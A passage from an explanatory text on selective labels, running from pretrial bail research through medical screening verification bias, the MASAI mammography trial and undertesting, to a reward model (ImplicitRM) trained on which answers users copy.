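Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant may wait for trial at home, often only after paying bail, or must stay in jail. The judge must predict whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. The court learns whether that prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. Data have selective labels when the true outcome is known only for cases that received one particular decision.

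Judges also act on things the data do not record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). If judges read such signals well, the people they jail are riskier than the people they release with the same records. A model trained on released defendants would then underestimate the risk of those who were jailed. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore these signals may be badly biased.

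A judge's mistake is visible when a release goes wrong but hidden when a defendant is jailed needlessly. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes economist Alex Albright's study of how this affects judges. In early 2011, Kentucky's risk score rated 90 per cent of cases as low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 per cent of those defendants without money bail. That June, a new law recommended no money bail for them. Releases without money bail then rose by 50 per cent among defendants just below the cut-off for high risk and did not change among those just above it. The scores had not changed, so Albright concludes that judges became more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame for a bad release. Training an assistant on complaints creates the opposite pressure, because the assistant's visible mistakes are false alarms.

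### Contraction on a hundred defendants

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for comparing an algorithm with a judge. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that each judge's 100 defendants are alike, ignoring chance differences. Judge A releases 90 people, 18 of whom fail to appear in court. Judge B releases 70, and 12 fail to appear. To find out whether an algorithm would choose better than B, a researcher takes four steps:

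1. Take the 90 defendants whom A released, since all of them have outcomes.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk.
3. Jail the riskiest on paper until the release rate matches B's. A has already jailed 10 people, so the algorithm jails 20 more.
4. Count the failures among the 70 who remain free.

| Algorithm's risk score | Released by A | Failed to appear | Still free after step 3 | Failures among them |
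|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Low | 40 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| All | 90 | 18 | 70 | 8 |

The algorithm and B jail the same number of people, but the algorithm leaves 8 failures and B leaves 12. Jailing 20 of A's released defendants at random would leave 14, so B does better than chance but worse than the algorithm. The researcher never has to guess what a jailed person would have done.

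The comparison is fair only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random. If A handled mostly minor charges, A's defendants would be safer than B's, and the comparison would wrongly credit the algorithm with the difference.

The method also requires the most lenient judge to release enough people. A's cases cannot show how the algorithm would perform if it released 95 people. If A had released only 75, the algorithm would have had five people to jail on paper, which would be a weak test of its ranking.

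Judges must also be about equally good at reading unrecorded signals. Suppose A is unusually perceptive, and 8 of the 10 people A jailed would have failed to appear. A judge of ordinary skill might have jailed 10 people of whom only 5 would have failed, leaving three more failures among the released. If nothing on record marked those three as risky, the algorithm would have ended up with 11 failures instead of 8, so most of its advantage over B would be due to A's skill.

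Even when these conditions hold, contraction tests a combination of judge and algorithm, because A's 10 jailed defendants stay in jail. Acting alone, the algorithm might release 6 of them and instead jail 6 more people from the medium-risk group. It would then have about 7 known failures and 0 to 6 unknown ones, for a total of 7 to 13, a range that includes B's 12.

A second judge can narrow the range. The algorithm would release 70 of A's defendants. A released 64 of them, of whom 57 appeared in court and 7 did not. Suppose the algorithm would also release 70 of another judge's 100 defendants, and that this judge released fewer of those 70 than A did but chose better, so that 59 appeared. Random assignment makes the two groups of 70 alike, so at least 59 in each would appear if all were released, and between 7 and 11 would fail to. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the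 decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that combining two decision-makers this way can give tighter limits than using only the most lenient one.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic. The paper treats the assignment of judges as an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision, and uses it to train models as well as test them.

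### The New York bail data

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They had 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided whether to release someone before trial. Using the age, current charges and criminal records of released defendants, they trained an algorithm made of many decision trees and tested it on cases not used in training. The main outcome, which they call "crime" for short, was failure to appear, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

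Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers then grouped judges by leniency and used contraction. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than only the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. If they had followed the algorithm, they could have achieved the same reduction in failures to appear while jailing fewer than half as many additional people.

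Kleinberg and colleagues point out that outcomes are missing only when the algorithm would release someone whom a judge jailed. When it would jail someone whom a judge released, the outcome is on record, and jailing would have prevented any failure to appear. Researchers can therefore directly test a rule that is stricter than the judges' decisions, but not one that is more lenient.

The study's best-known results depend on the second kind of change. The researchers estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. Either policy would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated what those people would have done from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records, then checked how the results changed if the jailed were riskier than they looked. These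 figures are therefore less certain than the contraction result.

### How much the lenient judge reveals about the jailed

Researchers can also calculate limits on the missing outcomes. In the example, at least 18 in every 100 of A's defendants would fail to appear if released. If all 10 of the people A jailed would have failed too, the total is 28. B's defendants are like A's, so between 18 and 28 of them would fail. Twelve did so after B released them, which leaves between 6 and 16 of the 30 whom B jailed, or 20 to 53 per cent. Without A's cases, the limits would be 0 and 100 per cent.

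*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) uses limits like these to test whether a judge makes systematic mistakes. A judge with a consistent cut-off releases people who seem less risky than the cut-off and jails the rest, whatever private information the judge has. If the judge's predictions are accurate on average, no released group should fail to appear more often than a jailed group would have. Suppose Judge B releases people with many missed hearings, and 60 per cent of them fail to appear. If B also jails a group in which at most 53 per cent would have failed to appear, private information cannot explain both decisions.

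But a difference in values could explain them, since B might think that jail does more harm to the first group. Rambachan therefore has to assume that some recorded characteristics, such as past missed hearings, affect a judge's predictions but not how much the judge minds jailing someone. He proves that without such an assumption, or without limits on the missing outcomes, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions.

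He estimates from the New York data that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes. These judges responded too weakly to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The 20 per cent figure is a share of judges, but when the study appeared in a journal in 2024, Courthouse News misreported it as meaning that algorithms would be 20 per cent more accurate than judges.

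Rambachan also objects that the earlier New York study pooled the judges. In his view, its conclusions about their decision-making require that judges have the same values and equally good private information, and that they value release equally for every kind of defendant. He analyses each judge separately. Under worst-case assumptions about the missing outcomes, replacing these judges' decisions only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk never reduced his measure of social welfare, and raised it by up to 20 per cent. Replacing all their decisions reduced it by up to 25 per cent under some weightings of missed hearings against jail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) extends this approach to an algorithm's error rates, which researchers can report as ranges when unrecorded factors influence who gets released.

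### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Contraction requires judges to be similarly skilled, but Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that they are not. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic region where judges saw a risk score but often overruled it. It compared each judge's rate of pretrial misconduct (missed hearings or new arrests) with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants.

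The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from differences between judges. In the example, 17.1 per cent of the people released by B failed to appear, compared with 20 per cent of those released by A. A straight line through these two points reaches 21.4 per cent for a judge who released everyone, which is within the limits of 18 and 28 per cent. The method requires the trend to continue beyond the most lenient judge, but it does not require judges to be equally skilled. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the rest.

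Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overruling it raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, but the better judges made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. If one of the better judges were also the most lenient, contraction would overstate how well an algorithm performs.

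*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and eight or so facts about criminal history. The recommendations did not significantly change how accurately judges decided who needed cash bail. The score alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble. A language model of the time also did worse than the judges.

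The trial could compare needless bail decisions even though nobody observed them, and the same reasoning works for A and B. Let T be the unknown number in every 100 defendants who would fail to appear if released. B jailed 30 people, including T − 12 who would have failed to appear, so B jailed 42 − T needlessly. A jailed 10, including T − 18 who would have failed to appear, so A jailed 28 − T needlessly. Neither number is known, but B's is 14 higher whatever T is. B prevented 6 more failures to appear than A but jailed 14 more people needlessly, so B's approach is better only if one failure to appear is worse than about 2.3 needless jailings.

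This works when two systems both make real decisions on randomly assigned cases. An algorithm that makes no real decisions has no observed outcomes of its own, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for its performance relative to the judges. The range was still narrow enough to show that the score did worse than the judges on missed hearings and new violent crime.

These findings need not conflict, because the researchers studied different algorithms and judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons of judges and algorithms have had mixed results, and that introducing risk scores has changed judges' decisions only modestly, if at all. They also find that studies validating risk scores often pay too little attention to how the outcomes came to be recorded.

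### When every expert agrees

Differences between judges cannot be used to learn about defendants whom every judge would jail. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that overlap fails for these defendants even if the data record everything the judges saw. An algorithm can only extrapolate to them from other defendants, and retraining does not necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) considers models whose decisions also change the population they are applied to, and gives an example in which training only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

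De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' agreement as evidence. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are always on record. If the model gives a case less than a 5 per cent chance of receiving the decision that reveals the outcome, they add the case to the training data with the experts' prediction as its label. They can then reweight the remaining cases in the usual way.

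They tested this on calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first call about each of 47,305 children. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and only for those calls do the data show whether the child was removed from home within two years. On the real data, the added labels made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model predicted dismissal with high confidence for few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that staff confidently dismissed many more calls and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and the added labels corrected it. Because the researchers had made these dismissals correct, the result does not show how often agreement among real staff can be trusted.

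Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that in New Hampshire people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If every judge jails such a defendant because the law requires it, their agreement is not evidence that the defendant would have fled. The researchers left the problem of misconceptions and biases shared by experts for future work. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports later simulations in which a related method did best in every case except its known failure mode.

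The method is more useful for flagging possible errors to investigate. If a model trained on outcomes assigns a high risk to cases that every expert dismisses, either the model or the experts must be wrong.

### A lenient judge for an AI assistant

With a symptom assistant, the outcome is revealed when the assistant sends a user to a doctor. The counterpart of the lenient judge is therefore the version of the assistant that sends the most people to a doctor. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 10,000 users to the usual version and 10,000 to a more cautious one, and clinics report back on everyone who was sent to a doctor.

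| | Usual version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Seriously ill among those escalated | 300 | 400 |

The two groups of users are alike, so at least 400 of the people who used the usual version were seriously ill. It missed at least 100 of them, so its sensitivity is at most 75 per cent. The true figure in this example is 60 per cent, but the clinic results for the usual version alone suggested 100 per cent. The developer also knows that the cautious version misses 100 fewer cases, even without knowing how many either version misses in total.

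Contraction can then test a new model before anyone uses it. The developer takes the 2,000 people whom the cautious version escalated and treats the 1,000 whom the new model rates safest as if they had been reassured. If 340 of the remaining 1,000 are seriously ill, this combination finds 40 more serious cases than the usual version with the same number of referrals.

Random assignment is easier here than in court, because developers already run A/B tests. Unrecorded signals are also less of a problem, because every version decides from a conversation the developer has on file. D'Amour notes that developers can apply an AI system to past cases, while nobody can find out how a loan officer would have decided without help. However, a new version might have asked the user a different question, and the old conversation would not contain the answer.

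The comparison also requires that the outcome depend only on the decision, not on who made it or how, and this condition is harder to meet. A released defendant is free whichever judge signed the order, but a user who is told to see a doctor can stay at home. If the cautious version is also more persuasive, more of its users will go, and clinics will find more illness among them for that reason alone. People who feel worse than they said in the chat may also be more likely to go, in which case outcomes would be missing not at random even among escalated users.

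Human reviewers could be used in the same way as judges if their decisions led to tests. Nurses on a telephone helpline, for example, probably differ in how often they tell callers to come in. But some nurses are likely to be better than others at interpreting a caller's voice, so the condition about equal skill could fail as it does for judges. The raters who supply preference data are less useful, because rejecting a calming answer does not send anyone to a doctor. Comparing strict and lenient raters therefore shows how their standards differ but not which patients were ill.

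Versions of the same assistant also learn from much the same data, so they may share blind spots. The cautious version might escalate many more borderline cases but still reassure every 25-year-old with a headache. Treating the versions' agreement as expertise would then mean labeling all of those reassurances correct, including the false ones.

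## Medical screening: finding the people who were wrongly told they were well

Comparing versions of an assistant cannot reveal an illness that every version misses. Medical screening has a similar problem, because it tests people without symptoms, and most of those with a clear result are not tested further. Doctors have worked on this problem for decades. They give the definitive test to some of the people whom the screening test cleared, or they wait and record who becomes ill.

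### Verification bias

The definitive test is often invasive, such as a biopsy, so people usually get it after a positive screening result but not after a negative one. Sensitivity measured only among people who had the definitive test is therefore too high, as it was for the invented symptom assistant. Statisticians call this verification bias.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people. It gives the definitive test to all 500 who test positive and to 475 chosen at random from the 9,500 who test negative.

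| Screening result | People | Verified | Diseased among those verified | Estimated diseased in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 500 | 40 | 40 |
| Negative | 9,500 | 475 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 975 | 41 | 60 |

Among verified people, the screening test caught 40 of 41 cases, a sensitivity of 98 per cent. But the programme verified only one in 20 negative results, so the one missed case it found represents about 20. The corrected sensitivity is 40/60, or 67 per cent.

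Specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, has the opposite bias. It is 51 per cent among verified people (474 of 934) and 95 per cent after correction. Without the correction, the test would appear to detect nearly all cases and give false positives to half of healthy people, when it really misses a third of cases and rarely gives a false positive.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. If D means disease, and + and − are the screening results, then

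sensitivity = P(D | +) × P(+) / [P(D | +) × P(+) + P(D | −) × P(−)]

The two disease rates, 40/500 among positives and 1/475 among negatives, come from the verified people, while P(+) and P(−) come from everyone screened. The estimated sensitivity is 0.004/0.006, or 0.67. This method is the same as inverse propensity weighting, with a verification propensity of 1 for positives and 0.05 for negatives.

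The formula assumes that only the screening result affects who gets verified. A random draw guarantees this, but doctors usually verify a negative result because something worries them, such as a lump or a family history. If the 475 people had been chosen because their doctors were worried, they would probably have been at higher risk than the other 9,025, and the correction would have overestimated the number of missed cases. Later versions of the formula can adjust for such reasons only if they were recorded. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes one version for programmes that use several screening tests.

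### How much rests on one case

The corrected sensitivity would have been 100 per cent if the random sample had contained no missed cases, 50 per cent if it had contained two, and 40 per cent if it had contained three. Such differences arise easily by chance. If the test really missed 20 people, a 5 per cent sample has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them and a 26 per cent chance of including at least two. Finding one case in a sample of 475 is compatible with a total of 1 to about 109 missed cases, which puts the sensitivity between 27 and 98 per cent.

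Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found this weakness in published research. A study of a cervical screening test had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent, because none of the verified women with a negative result had the disease. If one of them had had it, the figure would have fallen to 70 per cent.

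Cronin and Vickers also examined a study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The study found no cancers among men under 60 with very low PSA, but few of these men had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers estimated that there might have been well over 100 cancers in this group, using data from a trial in which men had biopsies whatever their PSA.

In their simulations, a study of 5,000 people with 10 per cent verified was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. As with Stripe's rarely released payments, the bootstrap does not reveal this uncertainty when the sample contains no missed case.

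If the programme in the example verified 1,900 negatives instead of 475, it would find four missed cases on average and have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding none. But 1,425 more people, nearly all of them healthy, would have a procedure that can cause complications.

Another option is to check the negative results that seem most likely to be wrong. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial. Researchers invited people with a clear mammogram but an AI risk score in the top 6.9 per cent, and randomly assigned some of those who took part to an MRI scan. This method finds missed cancers with far fewer scans than random selection would, but it provides no data on cleared people with lower scores.

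### Cancers that appear between screenings

Researchers can also follow patients over time to see whether signs of a missed disease appear. In PIOPED, a study of scans for blood clots in the lung, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray of the arteries. For the other 74, the investigators relied on whether signs of a clot appeared during follow-up, which may miss clots that dissolve unnoticed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a weaker check for negative results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

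Breast screening programmes depend on follow-up to find interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. A programme can link its records to a cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from hospitals and laboratories. The programme's files contain each woman's identity number and the date and result of every mammogram. A computer looks up the same numbers in the registry and picks out diagnoses that followed a clear result.

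A screening programme can find women who were wrongly told they were well even if they never complain or have forgotten the mammogram. But it must be able to identify everyone it screened, and it loses track of women who move abroad.

The programme's sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. In Germany, screening found 69.9 to 71.7 per cent of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

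An interval cancer may have started or become visible only after the mammogram, so radiologists have to look at the old images again to tell whether it was missed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists did this for 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. They could see signs of cancer on the earlier mammogram in 37 cases (31 per cent), but not in the other 82.

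Even this review involves judgement. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) reviewed 429 cases from southern Sweden in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* and needed a "minimal signs" category between missed cancers and truly clear images. Reviewers who know that a cancer later appeared may also see signs they would have passed over in routine screening.

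Counts of interval cancers also leave out some mistakes. If radiologists miss a slow-growing tumour, it may cause no symptoms before the next mammogram. If they find it then, the detection counts as a success for that round.

Despite these gaps, testing on interval cancers can reveal weaknesses that other tests miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent with the older one. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent before. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had found would have seen a clear improvement, even though the newer version was no better at flagging the cancers that screening had missed.

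### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial, the largest randomised test of AI in cancer screening, used interval cancers as its main outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

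*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts come from the journal's press text, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
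| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% range) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% range) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI support raised the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the upper limit was just below the 1.20 allowed. The interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, and the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the trial does not establish the 12 per cent reduction described in the press text. It does support the claim that AI-assisted reading does not miss many more cancers, which is valuable because an interim analysis found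 that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but harder to interpret. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers. Yet screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, for a total of 420 compared with 355 in the control group. Part of the gap may be chance. The rest would be cancers that remained undetected in the control group after two years. Some of these will appear later, and others might never cause harm. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its sensitivity was about 62 per cent, not 74.

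Random assignment also removes much of the need to review old images. New cancers should arise equally often in both groups, so any difference in interval cancers beyond chance comes from how the mammograms were read. But new cancers make any such difference harder to detect, because better reading cannot catch them. If 31 per cent of interval cancers were visible earlier, as in the Swiss review, better reading could have caught only about 29 of the 93 in the control group.

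By 2023 the MASAI researchers could report on cancers found at screening among the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* gives as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The interval-cancer results did not come out until January 2026, three years after the last woman joined. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI system, and the Norwegian researchers have since tested version 2.1. The trial also covered only one country, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

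### When doctors choose whom to test

A screening programme invites everyone in an age group, but in ordinary care doctors decide whom to test, partly on signs that no database contains. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that, for heart disease, this selective testing can do more than make a model inaccurate. Their models use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries.

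In an invented example, some heart disease does not appear on an ECG, and doctors catheterise a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them.

| ECG | People | Ill | Tested | Ill among tested | Ill among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | 90 (60%) | 10 of 850 (1%) |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 300 | 800 | 250 (31%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

A model trained on tested patients would learn that patients with a normal ECG are at higher risk than those with an abnormal one. The opposite is true of untested patients, the group for whom doctors need the model's help.

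Schubert and colleagues found this pattern in data from an American emergency department. They trained three models on catheterised patients to predict who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among such patients, but among untested patients their AUC for predicting a serious cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than chance. Another model, trained on Chinese patients to predict a condition that often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Models trained on types of heart attack that are easier to see on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71.

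The comparison is imperfect because a cardiac event does not prove that a diagnosis was missed, and some untested patients may have been too frail for the procedure. But the same reversal occurred in a simulation where the truth was known. Weighting patients by their estimated chance of being tested prevented the reversal when the estimate included the doctors' private information, but not when it used the ECG alone.

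Researchers rarely have that information. If patients reach doctors almost at random, they can compare doctors who test often with those who test rarely, as they do with judges. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, rely instead on two pieces of medical knowledge. Their model gives each person a risk score r, which combines recorded features with an unrecorded part, Z. With σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^−r), it assumes that

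chance of disease = σ(r)

chance of a test = σ(α × r + other influences)

The constant α measures how strongly testing follows risk. The other influences cover things such as screening rules and access to care.

The *expertise constraint* sets the other influences on testing to zero for some features. For example, the researchers might assume that height affects cancer testing only through its effect on cancer risk. If doctors then test tall people more often, the model infers that tall people are at higher risk. Decisions not to test people thus provide evidence about risk, even though those people's outcomes are missing.

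The *prevalence constraint* fixes the overall rate of disease at a figure from public health statistics. Balachandar and colleagues applied both constraints to 54,746 British women aged 45 or younger. Over ten years, 51 per cent had a mammogram, and about 3 per cent of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the overall rate at 2 per cent, which implies a rate of about 1 per cent among the untested, but the recorded rate in that group was only 0.05 per cent.

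Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose and then fell with age, which contradicts decades of research. Britain invites women for routine mammograms from age 50, so younger women who have one are often at unusually high risk. With the constraint, the estimated risk rose with age.

Some untested women attended a later visit, which allowed a partial check. Among them, 4.1 per cent of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6 per cent in the lowest fifth. This is encouraging, although women who return may differ from those who don't. The method also needs a trustworthy figure for the overall rate of the disease, and if doctors often overlook the disease, official statistics may miss the same cases as the training data.

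### Groups that doctors test less

Many medical datasets count untested patients as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, study what happens when doctors test some groups less than others. Suppose two groups each have 100 ill people, and doctors test 80 of them in one group and 40 in the other. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn that the less-tested group has half the risk of the other. If doctors use its predictions to decide whom to test, they will test that group even less.

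The damage depends on which group doctors undertest. In simulations, missing cases in a low-risk group hardly affected how well the model ranked each group's patients, with an AUC gap of at most 0.01. The gap grew when doctors undertested the high-risk group, which contained most of the cases. If the groups have the same features and the same risks, the model ranks both equally well, though it may still underestimate everyone's risk.

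In practice, racial differences in testing can be small, and which group is tested more can depend on the test. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients at two American hospitals by age, sex, complaint and urgency. White patients were about 2 percentage points more likely to have a blood count and just under 1 point more likely to have a blood culture, which detects infection. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to have a troponin test, which detects heart damage.

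A lower testing rate also does not prove that doctors missed more disease. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) found lower odds of testing for Black patients across 3.7 million emergency visits, but suggests that doctors may be overtesting White patients.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a correction that alternates between estimating how likely untested patients are to be ill and retraining the model on those estimates. They evaluated it on hospital data after hiding some of the sepsis diagnoses. Its median AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.63 for a model trained with every diagnosis. But the method cannot learn about kinds of patients whom nobody tests.

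### Blood tests for everyone

UK Biobank, a long-running health study, avoided selective testing by analysing blood from all its participants when they joined. As in the ChatGPT Health test, the check did not depend on anyone's decision about the case. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the blood results with medical records for 186,449 people.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
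|---|---|---|---|
| No record, among people with a result in the disease range | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Recorded within five years, among those with no record | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Fewer cases found by a model trained on records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

The last row compares models trained on medical records with models trained on the blood results. Each model chose 10 per cent of the people without a recorded diagnosis to test. For diabetes, the entire shortfall of the model trained on records came from non-white participants. Among them, it picked out 32 per cent of those with a diabetic blood result, while the model trained on blood results picked out 89 per cent. The second model did so by sending 74 per cent of non-white participants for testing, and only about 3 per cent of those sent had a diabetic result.

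Doctors recorded anaemia more often in non-white participants and in people from the most deprived areas, and differences in severity did not explain this. A researcher who assumed that disadvantaged groups always have more missing diagnoses would have corrected in the wrong direction.

Some of the missing records may reflect a reasonable decision to ignore a single borderline blood result. Among people with unrecorded anaemia who had another blood test a few years later, only 26 per cent were still in the anaemic range. But borderline results do not explain the shortfall for anaemia, because it grew from 29 to 48 per cent when Jeong and colleagues counted only more severe cases.

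The study also shows that follow-up can be a poor test. Of four anaemia models trained on different labels, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people whose blood was already anaemic. Mild anaemia may never lead someone to see a doctor, whereas a growing breast tumour usually does within a few years.

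## A reward model trained on copies and clicks

A developer who trains an AI assistant on what users do with its answers, such as copying or sharing them, risks treating uncopied answers as bad, much as a researcher might wrongly count untested patients as healthy. This feedback contains no clear sign of dislike. People often paste a good factual answer into their notes but rarely copy a good reply in a chat about their day, so an uncopied answer may be bad, or it may be a good one that the user had no reason to copy.

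Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the social media company Xiaohongshu, developed ImplicitRM for this problem. It trains a reward model on which answers people copied, while estimating which of the uncopied answers they liked.

### Dividing up an uncopied answer

The method assumes that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is also inclined to act. Each condition can be true or false, which gives four groups, and the log shows only which answers belong to the group where both are true.

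| Liked | Inclined to act | Copied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A clear summary that a student pastes into an essay plan |
| No | Yes | No | A muddled summary that the student would have copied if it were better |
| Yes | No | No | A kind reply that someone enjoys and leaves in the chat |
| No | No | No | A dull reply in the same chat |

Suppose the current estimates for an uncopied answer are a 60 per cent chance that the user liked it and a 30 per cent chance that the user was inclined to act. ImplicitRM treats these as independent once the text is known, so the chance of a copy was 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the chance of no copy was 0.82. The three remaining groups share that 0.82:

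- liked but not inclined to act: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 51 per cent of 0.82
- disliked but inclined to act: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 15 per cent
- disliked and not inclined to act: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 34 per cent

In training, this answer counts as 51 per cent liked and 49 per cent disliked. The naive method would count it as entirely disliked. Both methods count a copied answer as entirely liked.

The estimates come from two small networks that take the same numerical summary of the prompt and answer as input. One predicts whether the user liked the answer and later serves as the reward model. The other predicts the propensity, here the chance that the user was inclined to act. In each round, the method uses both networks' predictions to divide the uncopied answers among the groups, then holds those shares fixed and adjusts both networks to match them. In the example, the preference network moves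 towards 51 per cent and the propensity network towards 15 per cent. The next round starts from the new predictions.

### Why the usual corrections fall short

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on data that contain some known positives and many unlabelled cases that could be either positive or negative. The standard version assumes that every positive is equally likely to be labelled. If users copy 30 per cent of the answers they like, the developer can divide the probability that an answer is copied by 0.3 to get the probability that a user liked it.

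Dividing by 0.3 gives the wrong scores when people copy some kinds of response more often than others. Suppose they copy 60 per cent of the code they like but only 5 per cent of the chat replies they like. A chat reply that 90 per cent of users like then has a 4.5 per cent chance of being copied, and dividing by 0.3 gives it a score of 15 per cent. Code that only half of users like has a 30 per cent chance of being copied and gets a score of 100 per cent.

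Inverse propensity weighting, which Stripe uses for blocked payments, accounts for such differences but needs some observed outcomes of both kinds. Not copying an answer doesn't show that the user disliked it, so every weighted example would be a liked one. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) adapts the weights to this case. If e is the chance that a user copies a liked answer, each copied answer counts as 1/e liked answers and 1 − 1/e (a negative number) disliked ones. Each uncopied answer counts as one disliked answer.

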